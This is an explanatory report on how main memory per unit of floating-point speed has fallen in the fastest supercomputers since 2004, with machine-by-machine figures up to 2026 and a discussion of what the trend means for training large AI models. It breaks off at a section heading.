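# Falling memory per FLOP in leading supercomputers since 2004, and what it means for training very large models

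## What memory per FLOP measures

Until about 2004, the fastest supercomputers had roughly one byte of main memory for each floating-point operation they could do per second. The machines that have topped the world ranking since 2016 have between 0.002 and 0.014 bytes.

A supercomputer consists of thousands of computers, or nodes, that share a fast network and can work on a single problem. Its main memory holds the data while the processors work on them. Over thirty years, both the memory and the arithmetic speed of these machines have grown enormously, but arithmetic speed has grown faster. Kogge and Resnick (2014), in *Yearly Update*, a survey of hardware trends for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, found that the best machines had about one byte of memory for each operation per second before 2004, and that this ratio fell by about a quarter a year after that. The recent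 figures are calculated from the specifications of individual machines in Dongarra (2026), *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, and Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai (2020), *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers*.

Training an AI model takes arithmetic to adjust the model and memory to hold it. If memory keeps falling behind arithmetic, it could limit the size of models even when more arithmetic is available. Whether it will is hard to judge without first settling what memory per FLOP measures, because several different quantities are called "bytes per flop", and they can differ by a factor of more than a thousand for the same chip.

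### Operations, rates and bytes

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A training run takes a certain number of FLOP, whether it lasts a week or a year. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it can perform per second. Writers use "flops" for both, which causes confusion.

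"Memory per FLOP" is loose talk for memory divided by the rate. Dividing a machine's memory by a count of operations would make little sense, since any machine will do as many operations as you like if you leave it running. So the memory ratio is

memory ratio = bytes of main memory ÷ peak FLOP/s

and its inverse is the number of operations the machine can do each second on every byte it stores. At a ratio of 1 that is one operation per byte per second. At 0.01 it is a hundred. El Capitan, an American machine that led the ranking until June 2026, has 512 gigabytes on each of 11,520 nodes, or 5.9 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes), and a peak of 2.74 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s). Its ratio is therefore about 0.002, and it can do some 465 operations per second on each byte.

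Whether a low ratio is a problem depends on how many operations a program performs on each byte of its data. A program that needs ten thousand operations per byte could fill El Capitan's memory and keep the processors busy for at least 21 seconds before needing new data. A program that needs one operation per byte would get through the whole memory in about two thousandths of a second, if the data could reach the processors that fast. Its owner would probably have preferred a machine with more memory and less computing power.

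### Capacity and bandwidth

In practice, data cannot reach the processors fast enough to keep them running at peak speed. Memory *capacity* is how many bytes the memory holds, and memory *bandwidth* is how many bytes per second can move between memory and processor. If a problem exceeds the capacity, users must shrink it, split it or move part of it to slower storage. If it fits but the bandwidth is low, it runs slowly.

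"Memory per FLOP" can refer to either memory capacity or memory bandwidth. Bandwidth arguably fits the name better, because dividing bytes per second by FLOP per second gives bytes per FLOP, while dividing capacity by FLOP per second leaves an extra second in the units. Much of the literature uses the phrase in the bandwidth sense. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) gives "B/FLOP" figures for four generations of Nvidia chips, all of them bandwidth ratios. The "Byte-per-FLOP ratio" in *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory for running AI models, is also a bandwidth ratio. The University of Texas at Austin's *SC16 Invited Talk* (2016) uses the inverse, 64-bit operations per 64-bit word loaded, and calls it "machine balance". None of these figures can be compared with the 2004 figure of one byte, which is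 a capacity ratio.

Summit, the leading machine of 2018 and 2019, shows how the two ratios fit together. It had 2.8 petabytes of memory and a peak of 200.8 petaFLOP/s, so its capacity ratio was 0.014. Sim and colleagues put its bandwidth ratio at 0.13. From the first number, Summit could do about 72 operations a second on each stored byte. From the two together, it could read its whole memory only about nine times a second. To stay busy it had to do nearly eight operations on each byte every time it fetched one. (These are averages over fast and slow memory, so no real program would see exactly those figures.)

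Benchmarks show the same difference. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s on the test that decides the ranking and 22 petaFLOP/s, a hundredth as much, on a second test called HPCG. The machine had the same memory capacity in both tests, but HPCG does little arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory and fetches the numbers in an irregular order.

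### The TOP500, Linpack and the one-byte rule

Nearly all the long-run evidence on supercomputers comes from the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest machines published twice a year since June 1993. The list ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a dense system of n linear equations in n unknowns, where "dense" means that almost none of the coefficients are zero. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* require 64-bit arithmetic and let whoever runs the test choose n.

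TOP500 lists two speeds for each machine. Rmax is the highest rate the machine achieves on Linpack. Rpeak is a theoretical rate, calculated by multiplying the number of operations its processors can complete per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second. TOP500 likens Rpeak to a "speed of light" that no program will exceed. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives LineShine an Rmax of 2,198 petaFLOP/s and an Rpeak of 2,736, so it achieved 80 percent of its peak. Dividing memory by Rmax instead of Rpeak always gives a somewhat higher ratio.

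A machine can rank high on the list with a low memory ratio, because Linpack needs little memory for the amount of arithmetic it does. For n equations, the coefficients take 8n² bytes, and Kogge and Resnick give the operation count as roughly 2n³/3, so the arithmetic per byte rises with n. According to Dongarra, LineShine ran with n at 37,647,359. The matrix took up 11.3 of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory, and the run required about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which takes four and a half hours at the machine's measured speed. The machine did about three million operations for every byte in the matrix.

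People call a ratio low by comparison with an old rule of thumb that a balanced system has one megabyte of memory for each million instructions per second. *Petascale Computational Systems* (Bell, Gray and Szalay, 2005) credits the rule to the computer architect Gene Amdahl and scales it up in a table, which pairs a petabyte of memory with 10^15 operations per second and an exabyte (a thousand petabytes) with 10^18. By this rule, LineShine should have 2.7 exabytes of memory, but it has about one two-hundredth of that.

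The one-byte rule is useful as a fixed reference point for measuring change, but much less useful as a test of whether a machine has enough memory for a given job. Amdahl's version counted instructions of every kind, not only floating-point operations. Kogge and Resnick state the rule for floating-point operations and call it conventional wisdom. Nobody in this literature derives it from what programs need. Bell and colleagues, who had data-heavy science in mind, still thought it decent guidance after forty years and noted that the ratio had, if anything, risen since Amdahl's time. The speaker in the University of Texas at Austin talk observed that applications easily differ a hundredfold or more in how much arithmetic and bandwidth they need, so it would be surprising if one figure for memory capacity suited them all.

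### Which memory, and which arithmetic

Kogge and Resnick define main memory as the physical memory that holds lasting data and that running programs can address directly. This excludes the disks and flash drives of the file system, as well as caches, the small stores on the processor chip that keep copies of data in current use.

Many recent machines have two kinds of main memory. Ordinary DRAM, the standard memory chip, sits on separate modules beside the CPU, the general-purpose processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips right next to a processor, usually an accelerator, which is a chip for massed arithmetic such as a GPU. HBM is much faster than ordinary DRAM but holds less. Each node of Frontier, the American machine that led the TOP500 list from 2022 to 2024, has 512 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM on its CPU and 512 gigabytes of HBM, 64 on each of eight GPU dies,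 according to *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale* (2025). Counting both kinds instead of HBM alone therefore doubles Frontier's memory per FLOP.

Kogge and Resnick wanted separate figures for CPU memory and accelerator memory. In 2014 accelerator memory was mostly a staging area for data that lived on the CPU side, and they held that the CPU's memory set the size of the largest problem. They complained that many sources gave only the total, and their own data for machines with accelerators include both. Sim and colleagues added the two. LineShine's record run gives some support to counting the slower memory, since its 11.3-petabyte matrix could not have fitted in the machine's 1.5 petabytes of HBM. When AI models are trained on accelerators, the roles of the two memories are nearly reversed, because the chips run at full speed only on data in their own HBM and the CPU's DRAM serves as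 overflow space.

The arithmetic below the line is just as slippery, because it depends on precision, the number of bits in each number. Scientific codes mostly use 64 bits (FP64), AI training mostly 16 or 8 (FP16, FP8), and chips do short arithmetic faster. LineShine's peak goes from 2.7 exaFLOP/s in FP64 to 11 in FP16. With Dongarra's figures for its memory and speed, one machine yields all of these ratios:

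| Memory counted | Rate | Bytes per FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM and HBM, 13 petabytes | Linpack Rmax, FP64 | 0.0059 |
| DRAM and HBM, 13 petabytes | peak, FP64 | 0.0048 |
| DRAM and HBM, 13 petabytes | peak, FP16 | 0.0012 |
| HBM only, 1.5 petabytes | peak, FP64 | 0.00055 |
| HBM only, 1.5 petabytes | peak, FP16 | 0.00014 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about forty. Part of the drop from FP64 to FP16 occurs only because memory is measured in bytes, and a 16-bit number takes two bytes while a 64-bit number takes eight. LineShine does four times as many operations per second in FP16 and can store four times as many numbers, so its ratio of stored numbers to FLOP/s is the same in both formats.

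On AI chips, the ratio of memory to computing speed depends heavily on numerical precision. Dongarra and colleagues' table lists Nvidia's B200 at 40 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s) in FP64 and 2,250 in FP16, which is 56 times faster for numbers only four times shorter. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) lists up to 192 gigabytes of HBM for this chip, which gives a capacity ratio of 0.0048 bytes per FLOP/s in FP64 and 0.000085 in FP16. The chip's FP64 bandwidth ratio is about 0.2 bytes per FLOP, so comparing it with the FP16 capacity ratio would introduce an error of more than a factor of two thousand.

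The figures in *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* imply that the next chip in the series, the B300, has up to 288 gigabytes of memory but only about 1.3 teraFLOP/s in FP64, because Nvidia cut most of the 64-bit hardware. Its FP64 memory ratio is therefore above 0.2, a level that top supercomputers last had in the years after 2004, even though it has only 50% more memory than the B200. A 64-bit ratio is the right one for following the TOP500 over time, but it can be worthless for AI hardware.

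### What training asks of a machine

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. In each training step, the machine runs the model forward over a batch of tokens and measures the error in its predictions. It then works backward through the model to compute the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. An optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the parameters before the next batch.

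The arithmetic in this is easy to estimate for a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. On the way forward each parameter multiplies one value and the product goes into a sum, which makes 2 FLOP per token. The way back costs about twice as much, 2 FLOP to pass the error signal to the layer before and 2 for the parameter's own gradient. With N parameters and D tokens, a training run therefore takes about

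C ≈ 6ND

The FLOP estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which becomes significant for long stretches of text. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of parameters used on each token, which is only part of the total.

Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 30 hours at LineShine's peak FP16 speed, though a real run would take much longer because no training run sustains the peak. The parameters alone fill 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and training needs several times that much memory because it also stores gradients and optimizer state. Doubling the number of tokens would double the arithmetic without changing how much memory the parameters take up. The text is stored on disk and passes through main memory one batch at a time, so even a very large dataset doesn't need to fit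 there.

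## The trend fitted to the ten fastest machines, 1993 to 2014

The estimate that memory per FLOP falls by a quarter a year comes from one source, Kogge and Resnick's 2014 survey for Sandia. The survey gives several rates for this decline, from a halving about every three years to a halving every two. After twenty years, the ratio would be more than ten times lower at the fastest rate than at the slowest.

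### Drawing the curves

Kogge and Resnick plotted Rpeak, Rmax and memory against time for the ten fastest machines on each TOP500 list since 1993. The plots have logarithmic vertical scales, so steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, and they drew such lines through what they call "key regions" of the plots. The slope of each line gives an annual growth factor C, the value in one year divided by the value the year before. Over k years, the quantity grows by a factor of C^k.

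The machines fall into three groups by type of processor. Heavyweight machines use conventional processors at high clock rates, and until 2004 they filled the whole top ten. Lightweight machines, beginning with IBM's Blue Gene/L in 2004, use many simpler chips at lower clock rates. Hybrid machines, which arrived in 2008, pair a conventional processor with an accelerator.

Arithmetic speed grew at a nearly constant rate throughout, by a factor of 1.90 a year for Rpeak and 1.88 for Rmax. Memory grew slightly faster until 2004, by a factor of 2.0 a year. After that, the largest memory in the top ten rose in steps separated by long flat stretches, and Kogge and Resnick put its overall growth at a factor of "more like 1.52" a year.

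They also divided each machine's memory by its speed. In the best systems this ratio fell from about one byte per FLOP, which corresponds to a yearly factor of 0.75. The lines on the plots have slightly different slopes, 0.74 for Rpeak and 0.72 for Rmax. Lightweight and hybrid machines had even less memory for their speed. The 25% yearly fall therefore describes the machines in the top ten that had more memory for their speed, and many of the others were already below the line.

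The trend in arithmetic speed has good outside support. In *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), who edit the list, fitted a growth factor of 1.89 a year to the speed of the machines that led it each November from 1993 to 2014. They did not fit a curve to memory. They write that users often ask for more data on memory, but that collecting it consistently would first require a precise definition, which is often hard to formulate.

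### Checking the rates against each other

If memory doubled every year before 2004 while Rpeak grew by a factor of 1.90, the ratio of memory to Rpeak rose by about 5 percent a year, or about three quarters from 1993 to 2004. "About one byte" is therefore a rounded figure for a period when the ratio was probably rising, which fits the remark by Bell and colleagues that it had risen since Amdahl's time.

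The figures for the years after 2004 are harder to reconcile. Kogge and Resnick gloss the factor of 0.75 as "about 1/2 every 2 years". The halving time for a yearly factor r is

halving time = ln 0.5 ÷ ln r

which for 0.75 gives 2.4 years. Halving every two years would take a factor of 0.71. The growth factors for memory and arithmetic give yet another answer, because 1.52 ÷ 1.90 is 0.80, and at that rate the ratio takes 3.1 years to halve. These differences look small from one year to the next, but they compound:

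| Basis for the rate | Yearly factor | Halving time | Fall over 10 years | Fall over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1/2 every 2 years" | 0.71 | 2.0 years | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
| Plotted line, Rmax | 0.72 | 2.1 years | 27-fold | 713-fold |
| Plotted line, Rpeak | 0.74 | 2.3 years | 20-fold | 412-fold |
| Stated in the text | 0.75 | 2.4 years | 18-fold | 315-fold |
| Memory growth ÷ Rpeak growth | 0.80 | 3.1 years | 9-fold | 87-fold |

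A machine that began with one byte of memory per FLOP/s in 2004 would have had about 0.11 bytes per FLOP/s in 2014 at the slowest of these rates and 0.03 at the fastest. By 2024 it would have had between 0.0115 and 0.001.

Kogge and Resnick do not explain the gap between 0.75 and 0.80. For both 0.75 and 1.52 to hold, arithmetic would have had to grow by a factor of 2.03 a year after 2004, which it may have done. The 1.90 is an average over two decades, and rates over shorter periods depend heavily on the start and end dates. Japan's Earth Simulator led the list from June 2002 to June 2004 with 35.86 teraFLOP/s, and China's Tianhe-2 led from June 2013 to the end of 2015 with 33.9 petaFLOP/s. The growth factor between these two machines is 2.14 a year if counted from June 2004 to June 2013, but 1.77 if counted from June 2002 to June 2014. In *Reading the Tea-Leaves*, a 2014 conference talk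 with many of the same plots, Kogge rounded the growth of the TOP500 to a doubling every year, which would multiply the ratio by 0.76 each year.

Another possible reason is that the two calculations use different machines. The 1.52 describes the largest memory in the top ten, while the 0.75 describes the machines with the best ratios. Suppose one machine has 100 terabytes (a terabyte is 10^12 bytes) and 100 teraFLOP/s, and another has 50 terabytes and 400 teraFLOP/s. The best ratio is 1, but the largest memory divided by the highest speed is 0.25. If a later machine leads on both counts, with 200 terabytes and 1,600 teraFLOP/s, both figures become 0.125. The best ratio has then fallen eightfold, while the other figure has only halved. This could easily have happened after 2004, when machines of very different design shared the top ten.

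The fitted rates are not reliable to the second decimal place. Rmax grew slightly more slowly than Rpeak, so memory per Rmax should have fallen slightly more slowly than memory per Rpeak. The plotted lines show the reverse, at 0.72 for memory per Rmax and 0.74 for memory per Rpeak. Kogge and Resnick give no margin of error for any of the lines, but this mismatch suggests an uncertainty of at least two or three hundredths, which is enough to change the twenty-year figure by hundreds.

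Kogge and Resnick did not extrapolate the decline. Their model of future heavyweight machines, with assumptions running to 2026, keeps memory per FLOP/s at the level of Red Storm, a 2006 Sandia machine, and assumes designers will add memory cards wherever denser chips are not enough. For lightweight machines, they keep the ratio of Blue Gene/L. They note that the heavyweight assumption goes against the downward trend in their data. The 0.75 figure describes about ten years of machines and is not based on a theory of why the ratio should keep falling at that rate.

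### Memory per core

A core is the part of a processor that carries out a program's instructions, and until 2004 a processor in these machines normally had one. The largest machines then had about 10,000 cores, and that number was hardly growing, so nearly all the new memory increased the amount per core. Kogge and Resnick found that memory per core grew by a factor of more than 1.5 a year between 2000 and 2004. After that, it stayed flat or shrank.

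This fits the other growth factors fairly well. After 2004 the number of cores grew by a factor of 1.67 a year and memory by 1.52, so memory per core fell by about 9 percent a year (1.52 ÷ 1.67 = 0.91). Peak speed grew by a factor of 1.90 a year, so peak speed per core rose by about 14 percent a year (1.90 ÷ 1.67 = 1.14). Dividing 0.91 by 1.14 gives 0.80 again. At that rate, a little under half of the decline came from cores having less memory, and the rest from cores getting faster.

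The later record looks closer to flat than to a steady loss. Khan, Sim and colleagues studied system balance in 28 machines that ranked in the top five between 2009 and 2019, and most had about one gigabyte (10^9 bytes) of memory per core. Machines with accelerators averaged 0.7 gigabytes per core and the others 1.3. The accelerator machines had more memory in total, but they had so many more cores that each got less. They had 3.3 gigabytes of DRAM for each CPU core and 0.2 gigabytes of HBM for each accelerator core.

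Memory per core can therefore hold steady while memory per FLOP/s keeps falling, as long as each core gets faster. Memory per core also depends on what counts as a core. Kogge and Resnick count a block of 16 to 48 simple arithmetic units on a GPU as a single core, because the units all execute one stream of instructions. Counting each unit separately would make the GPU's memory per core look far smaller.

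The paper's summary puts memory per node and per core clock cycle "almost two orders of magnitude" below historical levels. The fitted growth factors give a much smaller fall. Total clock cycles per second over all cores grew by a factor of 1.81 a year and memory by 1.52, so memory per cycle fell about sixfold in ten years. A nearly hundredfold fall may be true of the hybrid machines with the least memory per cycle, which the summary singles out, but not of the overall trend.

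### How firm is 2004?

Kogge and Resnick read the break year from graphs rather than testing for it statistically. In those graphs, clock rates stop rising at about the same time as processors begin to have more than one core and memory per core stops growing. Kogge and Resnick trace all three changes to technical barriers that chip designers met around 2004.

The change is easiest to see on the graph of growth in the average Rmax of each year's ten fastest machines. The graph shows this growth, measured over three-year intervals and converted to a yearly factor, alongside memory per core and the other quantities. Three-year intervals smooth out the noise, but a sudden change in one year affects every interval that contains it, so the break could be placed a year or so earlier or later and still fit the plot.

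Blue Gene/L, with its small memory, also entered the list in 2004, so a change in the mix of machines could look like a change in how much memory designers gave them. In the survey's 2013 edition, Kogge and Resnick reported that the largest heavyweight memory stayed flat for four years after 2004, while lightweight machines fell as much as ten times behind. Since growth also stopped in the older heavyweight type, the break does not depend on the new designs alone.

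The earlier edition has the same 0.75 a year and the same remark about halving every two years. Instead of the 1.52, it states that the largest memories were by then about a tenth of what they would have been if memory had kept doubling every year. A tenfold shortfall after eight or nine years corresponds to a yearly growth factor of 1.50 to 1.55, so the two editions agree on memory growth. In both, that growth is hard to reconcile with a ratio that is multiplied by 0.75 each year.

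Kogge and Resnick do not draw this conclusion, but the 2013 account also suggests that most of the loss between 2004 and 2013 came in one large setback, after which the biggest memories kept up with arithmetic for a while. Memory that stood still for four years would have been 16 times short of the doubling line by 2008. If it was only ten times short in 2013, it must have more than doubled each year on average in between, and so grown faster than arithmetic. These are rough readings from a graph, but even if the standstill lasted only three years, memory would have grown by a factor of 1.93 a year afterwards, which is about the pace of arithmetic. The much lower ratios of the leading machines since 2016 show that memory later fell further behind. A decline that comes in steps is a poor basis for a constant yearly rate, because a line fitted from 2004 to 2008 would have a very different slope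 from one fitted from 2008 to 2013.

### Ten machines at a time

The sample also contains fewer distinct machines than data points. It has about four hundred points, twenty a year for two decades, but a machine appears again on every list while it stays in the top ten. The Earth Simulator contributed at least five points, all with the same speed. Such repeats tend to keep old ratios on the plot after newer machines have different ones. Kogge and Dally (2022), in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, later avoided this problem by plotting machines only at the date they first appeared.

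Another flaw in the hybrid points is that they include accelerator memory, which Kogge and Resnick would have preferred to leave out. Excluding it would put the hybrid machines even lower, because the accelerators' arithmetic would still count in the denominator. It would not affect the heavyweight machines or the drop in memory growth that Kogge and Resnick saw in them after 2004. For AI training, excluding accelerator memory would be the wrong correction, because that memory matters most.

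The trend leaves out the other 490 machines on each list. Strohmaier and colleagues found that the speed of the last machine on the list grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008 and 1.55 a year afterwards, mainly because buyers stopped adding processors as quickly. If the memory of these smaller machines grew by a factor of 1.52 a year after 2008, their memory per FLOP would have fallen by 2 percent a year. Nobody in this literature has fitted a trend for them, so the 0.75 should not be taken as a rate for supercomputers in general.

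Growth in arithmetic performance also changed among the fastest machines. Kogge and Dally date the change to 2013, a year before Kogge and Resnick published the factor of 1.90. If arithmetic growth slowed and memory growth did not, memory per FLOP would have fallen more slowly from then on.

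## Machine-by-machine figures from 2004 to 2026

Kogge and Resnick's data end in 2014. Six new machines have since taken first place on the TOP500, one every second year from 2016 to 2026. Dividing each machine's memory by its peak speed shows whether the ratio kept falling by a quarter a year. The TOP500 lists include speed, cores and power but not memory, so the memory figures come from operators, manufacturers and users, and they vary in quality.

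### Summit, worked in full

Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2018), which operated Summit, lists 4,608 nodes, each with 512 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM and 96 gigabytes of HBM. That makes

4,608 × (512 + 96) = 2,801,664 gigabytes

which is exactly the total that Sim and colleagues took from the TOP500's data on the machine. They give its peak as 200,795 teraFLOP/s, so

memory ratio = (2,801,664 × 10^9) ÷ (200,795 × 10^12) = 0.014

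A ratio of 1 in 2004, multiplied by 0.75 each year, would have fallen to 0.75^14 = 0.018 in 2018. Summit's ratio was slightly lower, at a level the fitted trend would reach about ten months later.

Oak Ridge also advertises more than 10 petabytes of "total system memory" for Summit. Both that figure and the 39.7 terabytes per rack in *Summit System Overview* (Papatheodore, 2018) include 1,600 gigabytes of flash storage per node. Flash isn't main memory by Kogge and Resnick's definition, and counting it would raise the ratio to 0.05.

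### The leading machines since 2002

The Earth Simulator had 640 nodes with 16 gigabytes each, according to *Earth Simulator(ES1) System Overview* from JAMSTEC, the Japanese marine science agency that ran it. *Overview of the Blue Gene/L system architecture*, by Gara, Blumrich and colleagues at IBM, gives BlueGene/L 65,536 nodes with 512 megabytes each. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Expanded BlueGene/L supercomputer sets new mark* reports that a later expansion added 40,960 nodes, each with twice the memory. Fujitsu's *K computer* (2012) puts that machine's memory at 1.4 petabytes, and RIKEN, the institute that ran it, gives 16 gigabytes per processor.

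The node counts and memory figures for Sunway TaihuLight, Fugaku and Frontier come from Dongarra. Most of the peak speeds come from the ranking: TOP500 (2006) for BlueGene/L, TOP500 (2011) for the K computer and TOP500 (2026) for the machines still in the top ten. The table's last column shows the fitted trend, starting from 1 in 2004.

| Machine and year | HBM, terabytes | Other DRAM, terabytes | Rpeak, petaFLOP/s | Memory ratio | Trend at 0.75 a year |
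|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator, 2002 | none | 10 | 0.041 | 0.25 | |
| BlueGene/L, 2005 | none | 34 | 0.367 | 0.09 | 0.75 |
| BlueGene/L, expanded, 2007 | none | 75 | 0.596 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Roadrunner, 2008 | none | 98 | 1.376 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| K computer, 2011 | none | 1,410 | 11.28 | 0.125 | 0.13 |
| Sunway TaihuLight, 2016 | none | 1,311 | 125.4 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| Summit, 2018 | 442 | 2,359 | 200.8 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
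| Fugaku, 2020 | 5,087 | none | 537.2 | 0.0095 | 0.010 |
| Frontier, 2022 | 4,817 | 4,817 | 2,056 | 0.0047 | 0.0056 |
| El Capitan, 2024 | 5,760 | none | 2,821 | 0.0020 | 0.0032 |
| LineShine, 2026 | 1,452 | 11,612 | 2,736 | 0.0048 | 0.0018 |

Neither Dongarra's comparison nor the TOP500 lists give total memory for Titan and Tianhe-2A, which both led between 2012 and 2016, or for Aurora, which ranked fourth in June 2026. The figures for Titan and Tianhe-2A are missing from the years when the leaders' memory per FLOP fell fastest. It dropped twelvefold between the K computer and TaihuLight, or by about 39 percent a year.

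Roadrunner's memory is the least certain figure because it comes from a press report, TechRadar's *IBM's Roadrunner takes supercomputer crown*. It does work out to a round 8 gigabytes for each of the machine's 12,240 Cell processors. Linpack provides a rough check, because the matrix has to fit in memory. TOP500 lists a Roadrunner run with 2,249,343 equations, whose matrix took up 40 terabytes, so the ratio was at least 0.03. For the Earth Simulator, TOP500's problem size implies a matrix of 9.2 terabytes, close to the stated 10.

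Sources differ on El Capitan's node count. Dongarra gives 11,520, the TOP500's core count implies 11,250, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists 11,136 for the machine as first installed. The ratio rounds to 0.002 with any of these counts. The reference page *El Capitan* says the first record run took 6,306 seconds at 1.742 exaFLOP/s. That is 1.1 × 10^22 operations, enough for a matrix of about 5.2 petabytes, so the run must have used most of the memory.

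The sources for LineShine also disagree. Dongarra's table lists 32 gigabytes of HBM and 256 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM per processor, but one passage in the same report gives about twice as much, which would double the memory per FLOP. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a human-scale brain simulation run on the machine, agrees with the table. It also gives the number of nodes as 22,680, which at 576 gigabytes per node makes a total of 13.1 petabytes.

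The second significant digit of any ratio in the table is doubtful, but most differences between machines are much larger than this uncertainty. The table treats every gigabyte as 10^9 bytes, but Livermore counts in binary gigabytes, which are 7 percent larger and would make El Capitan's ratio 0.0022. For Frontier, *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026) gives 9,856 nodes instead of Dongarra's 9,408, and a peak of 191 teraFLOP/s per node instead of 214. Those figures would make Frontier's ratio 0.0054.

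### The leaders never had one byte

The trend starts from one byte of memory per FLOP/s in 2004, but the Earth Simulator, which led the list until that year, had a quarter of a byte. Its two predecessors, ASCI Red and ASCI White, had about half a byte per FLOP/s of Linpack speed, and less per FLOP/s of peak speed. *Towards Parallel Computing on the Internet*, by Sundararajan and Harwood, lists 1.212 terabytes and a Linpack speed of 2.38 teraFLOP/s for ASCI Red, and 4 terabytes and 7.304 teraFLOP/s for ASCI White.

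Kogge and Resnick's line follows the best ratios in the top ten, however, not the leader's, and in 2005 one of the best belonged to Red Storm, ranked sixth. Sundararajan and Harwood give it 31.2 terabytes and a peak of 41.47 teraFLOP/s, a ratio of 0.75, which is exactly what the trend predicts for that year. The machines ranked third to fifth had between 0.33 and 0.37, and BlueGene/L, in first place, had 0.09. (Sundararajan and Harwood would put BlueGene/L lower still, because they credit it with only 16 terabytes, half of what Gara and colleagues' figure per node implies.)

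The size of the decline therefore depends on which 2004 figure is the baseline. LineShine's ratio is about one two-hundredth of the nominal one byte of 2004, but one fiftieth of the ratio of the Earth Simulator, which led the list in early 2004. Between those two machines, the ratio fell by 15 percent a year. Comparing "one byte" with 0.005 exaggerates the change in the leading machines, because the first figure reflects the best ratios of its period and the second is the ratio of a single leader.

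The ratio can also rise within the life of one machine. The 2007 expansion of BlueGene/L raised its peak speed by 62 percent and more than doubled its memory, so the ratio rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

### Did the decline continue after 2014?

Memory per FLOP kept falling until 2022, at close to the fitted rate. Summit, Fugaku and Frontier all had ratios within about 25% of those predicted by a trend line that Kogge and Resnick drew before any of the three existed. TaihuLight had only a third of its predicted ratio.

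These machines' figures also help to choose among the rates of decline that Kogge and Resnick's survey left open. A 20% annual decline would have brought the ratio to 0.018 bytes per FLOP/s by 2022, and halving every two years would have brought it to about 0.002. Frontier's ratio of 0.0047 is much closer to the 0.0056 that a 25% annual decline would have produced.

El Capitan then fell below the trend line, with about two thirds of the predicted ratio. LineShine's ratio is 2.7 times the 0.0018 that the trend predicts for 2026, and more than twice El Capitan's, although the two machines have nearly the same peak speed.

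A least-squares line through the logarithms of the six leaders' ratios since 2016 falls by 14 percent a year, a factor of 0.86. This suggests a slower decline, but the 95 percent range for the factor, 0.73 to 1.01, includes both the old rate and no decline. The factor is 0.80 if only LineShine is left out and 0.90 if only El Capitan is. With so few machines, one design can change the result, and the ratios since 2022 are probably better described as scattered than as falling more slowly.

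The trends are clearer for memory and arithmetic separately. From the K computer to LineShine, the leading machine's memory grew ninefold in fifteen years, or 16 percent a year, while its peak speed grew 243-fold, or 44 percent a year. Kogge and Resnick had found annual growth of 52 percent for memory and 90 percent for peak speed. Because both have slowed a great deal, the rate at which the ratio between them falls has changed less than either growth rate.

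Some leading machines had less total memory than earlier, slower ones. TaihuLight had eleven times the K computer's peak speed but slightly less memory. El Capitan has 37 percent more peak speed than Frontier but 40 percent less memory. Some problems with very large datasets would have fitted in the older machine's memory but not in the newer one's.

Comparing only the leaders also departs slightly from Kogge and Resnick's method, which counts every machine in the top ten for as long as it stays there. The K computer was still fifth in June 2016, when its ratio was four times the trend value. In June 2026 Fugaku was still ninth, with a ratio of 0.0095, more than five times the trend value for that year. The highest ratio in the top ten has fallen by no more than 19 percent a year since 2004.

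Old machines are likely to keep this measure higher than it would be for new machines alone. LineShine kept first place in the November 2026 list, and TOP500 reported that the turnover of new systems had fallen to a historic low. Counting only new machines would avoid this but leave only a handful of data points.

### Some of the spread comes from design choices

Japan's successors to the Earth Simulator show how much the ratio depends on what a machine is for. JAMSTEC's *Earth Simulator(ES2) System Overview* gives the second version 20 terabytes and 131 teraFLOP/s, a ratio of 0.15. The third has 320 terabytes and 1.3 petaFLOP/s according to JAMSTEC, returning the ratio to its 2002 level of 0.25. Hardware therefore did not force the ratio down in every large computer. But the third version had only about an eighth of the K computer's peak speed, so it does not show that a machine at the top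 of the list could have had the same ratio at an affordable price.

Two Chinese machines outside the June 2026 top ten widen the range of memory ratios among exascale systems, which reach 10^18 FLOP/s or more. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a paper on simulating reactor steel, reports that New Sunway has 107,520 nodes with 96 gigabytes each and a peak of 1.5 exaFLOP/s, or 0.007 bytes per FLOP/s. Tianhe-3 has more than 110,000 nodes and a peak of 1.6 exaFLOP/s. Each node has four acceleration zones with 32 gigabytes each, so the machine has at least 14 petabytes in total, or about 0.009 bytes per FLOP/s.

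The exascale machines therefore range from 0.002 to 0.009. Some of this spread comes from differences in node speed. Summit, Frontier and LineShine all have 512 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM per node, but Summit's nodes do 42 teraFLOP/s, LineShine's 121 and Frontier's about 200. El Capitan's nodes have no ordinary DRAM, because the CPU and GPU parts of its chips share one pool of HBM.

### High-bandwidth memory kept pace

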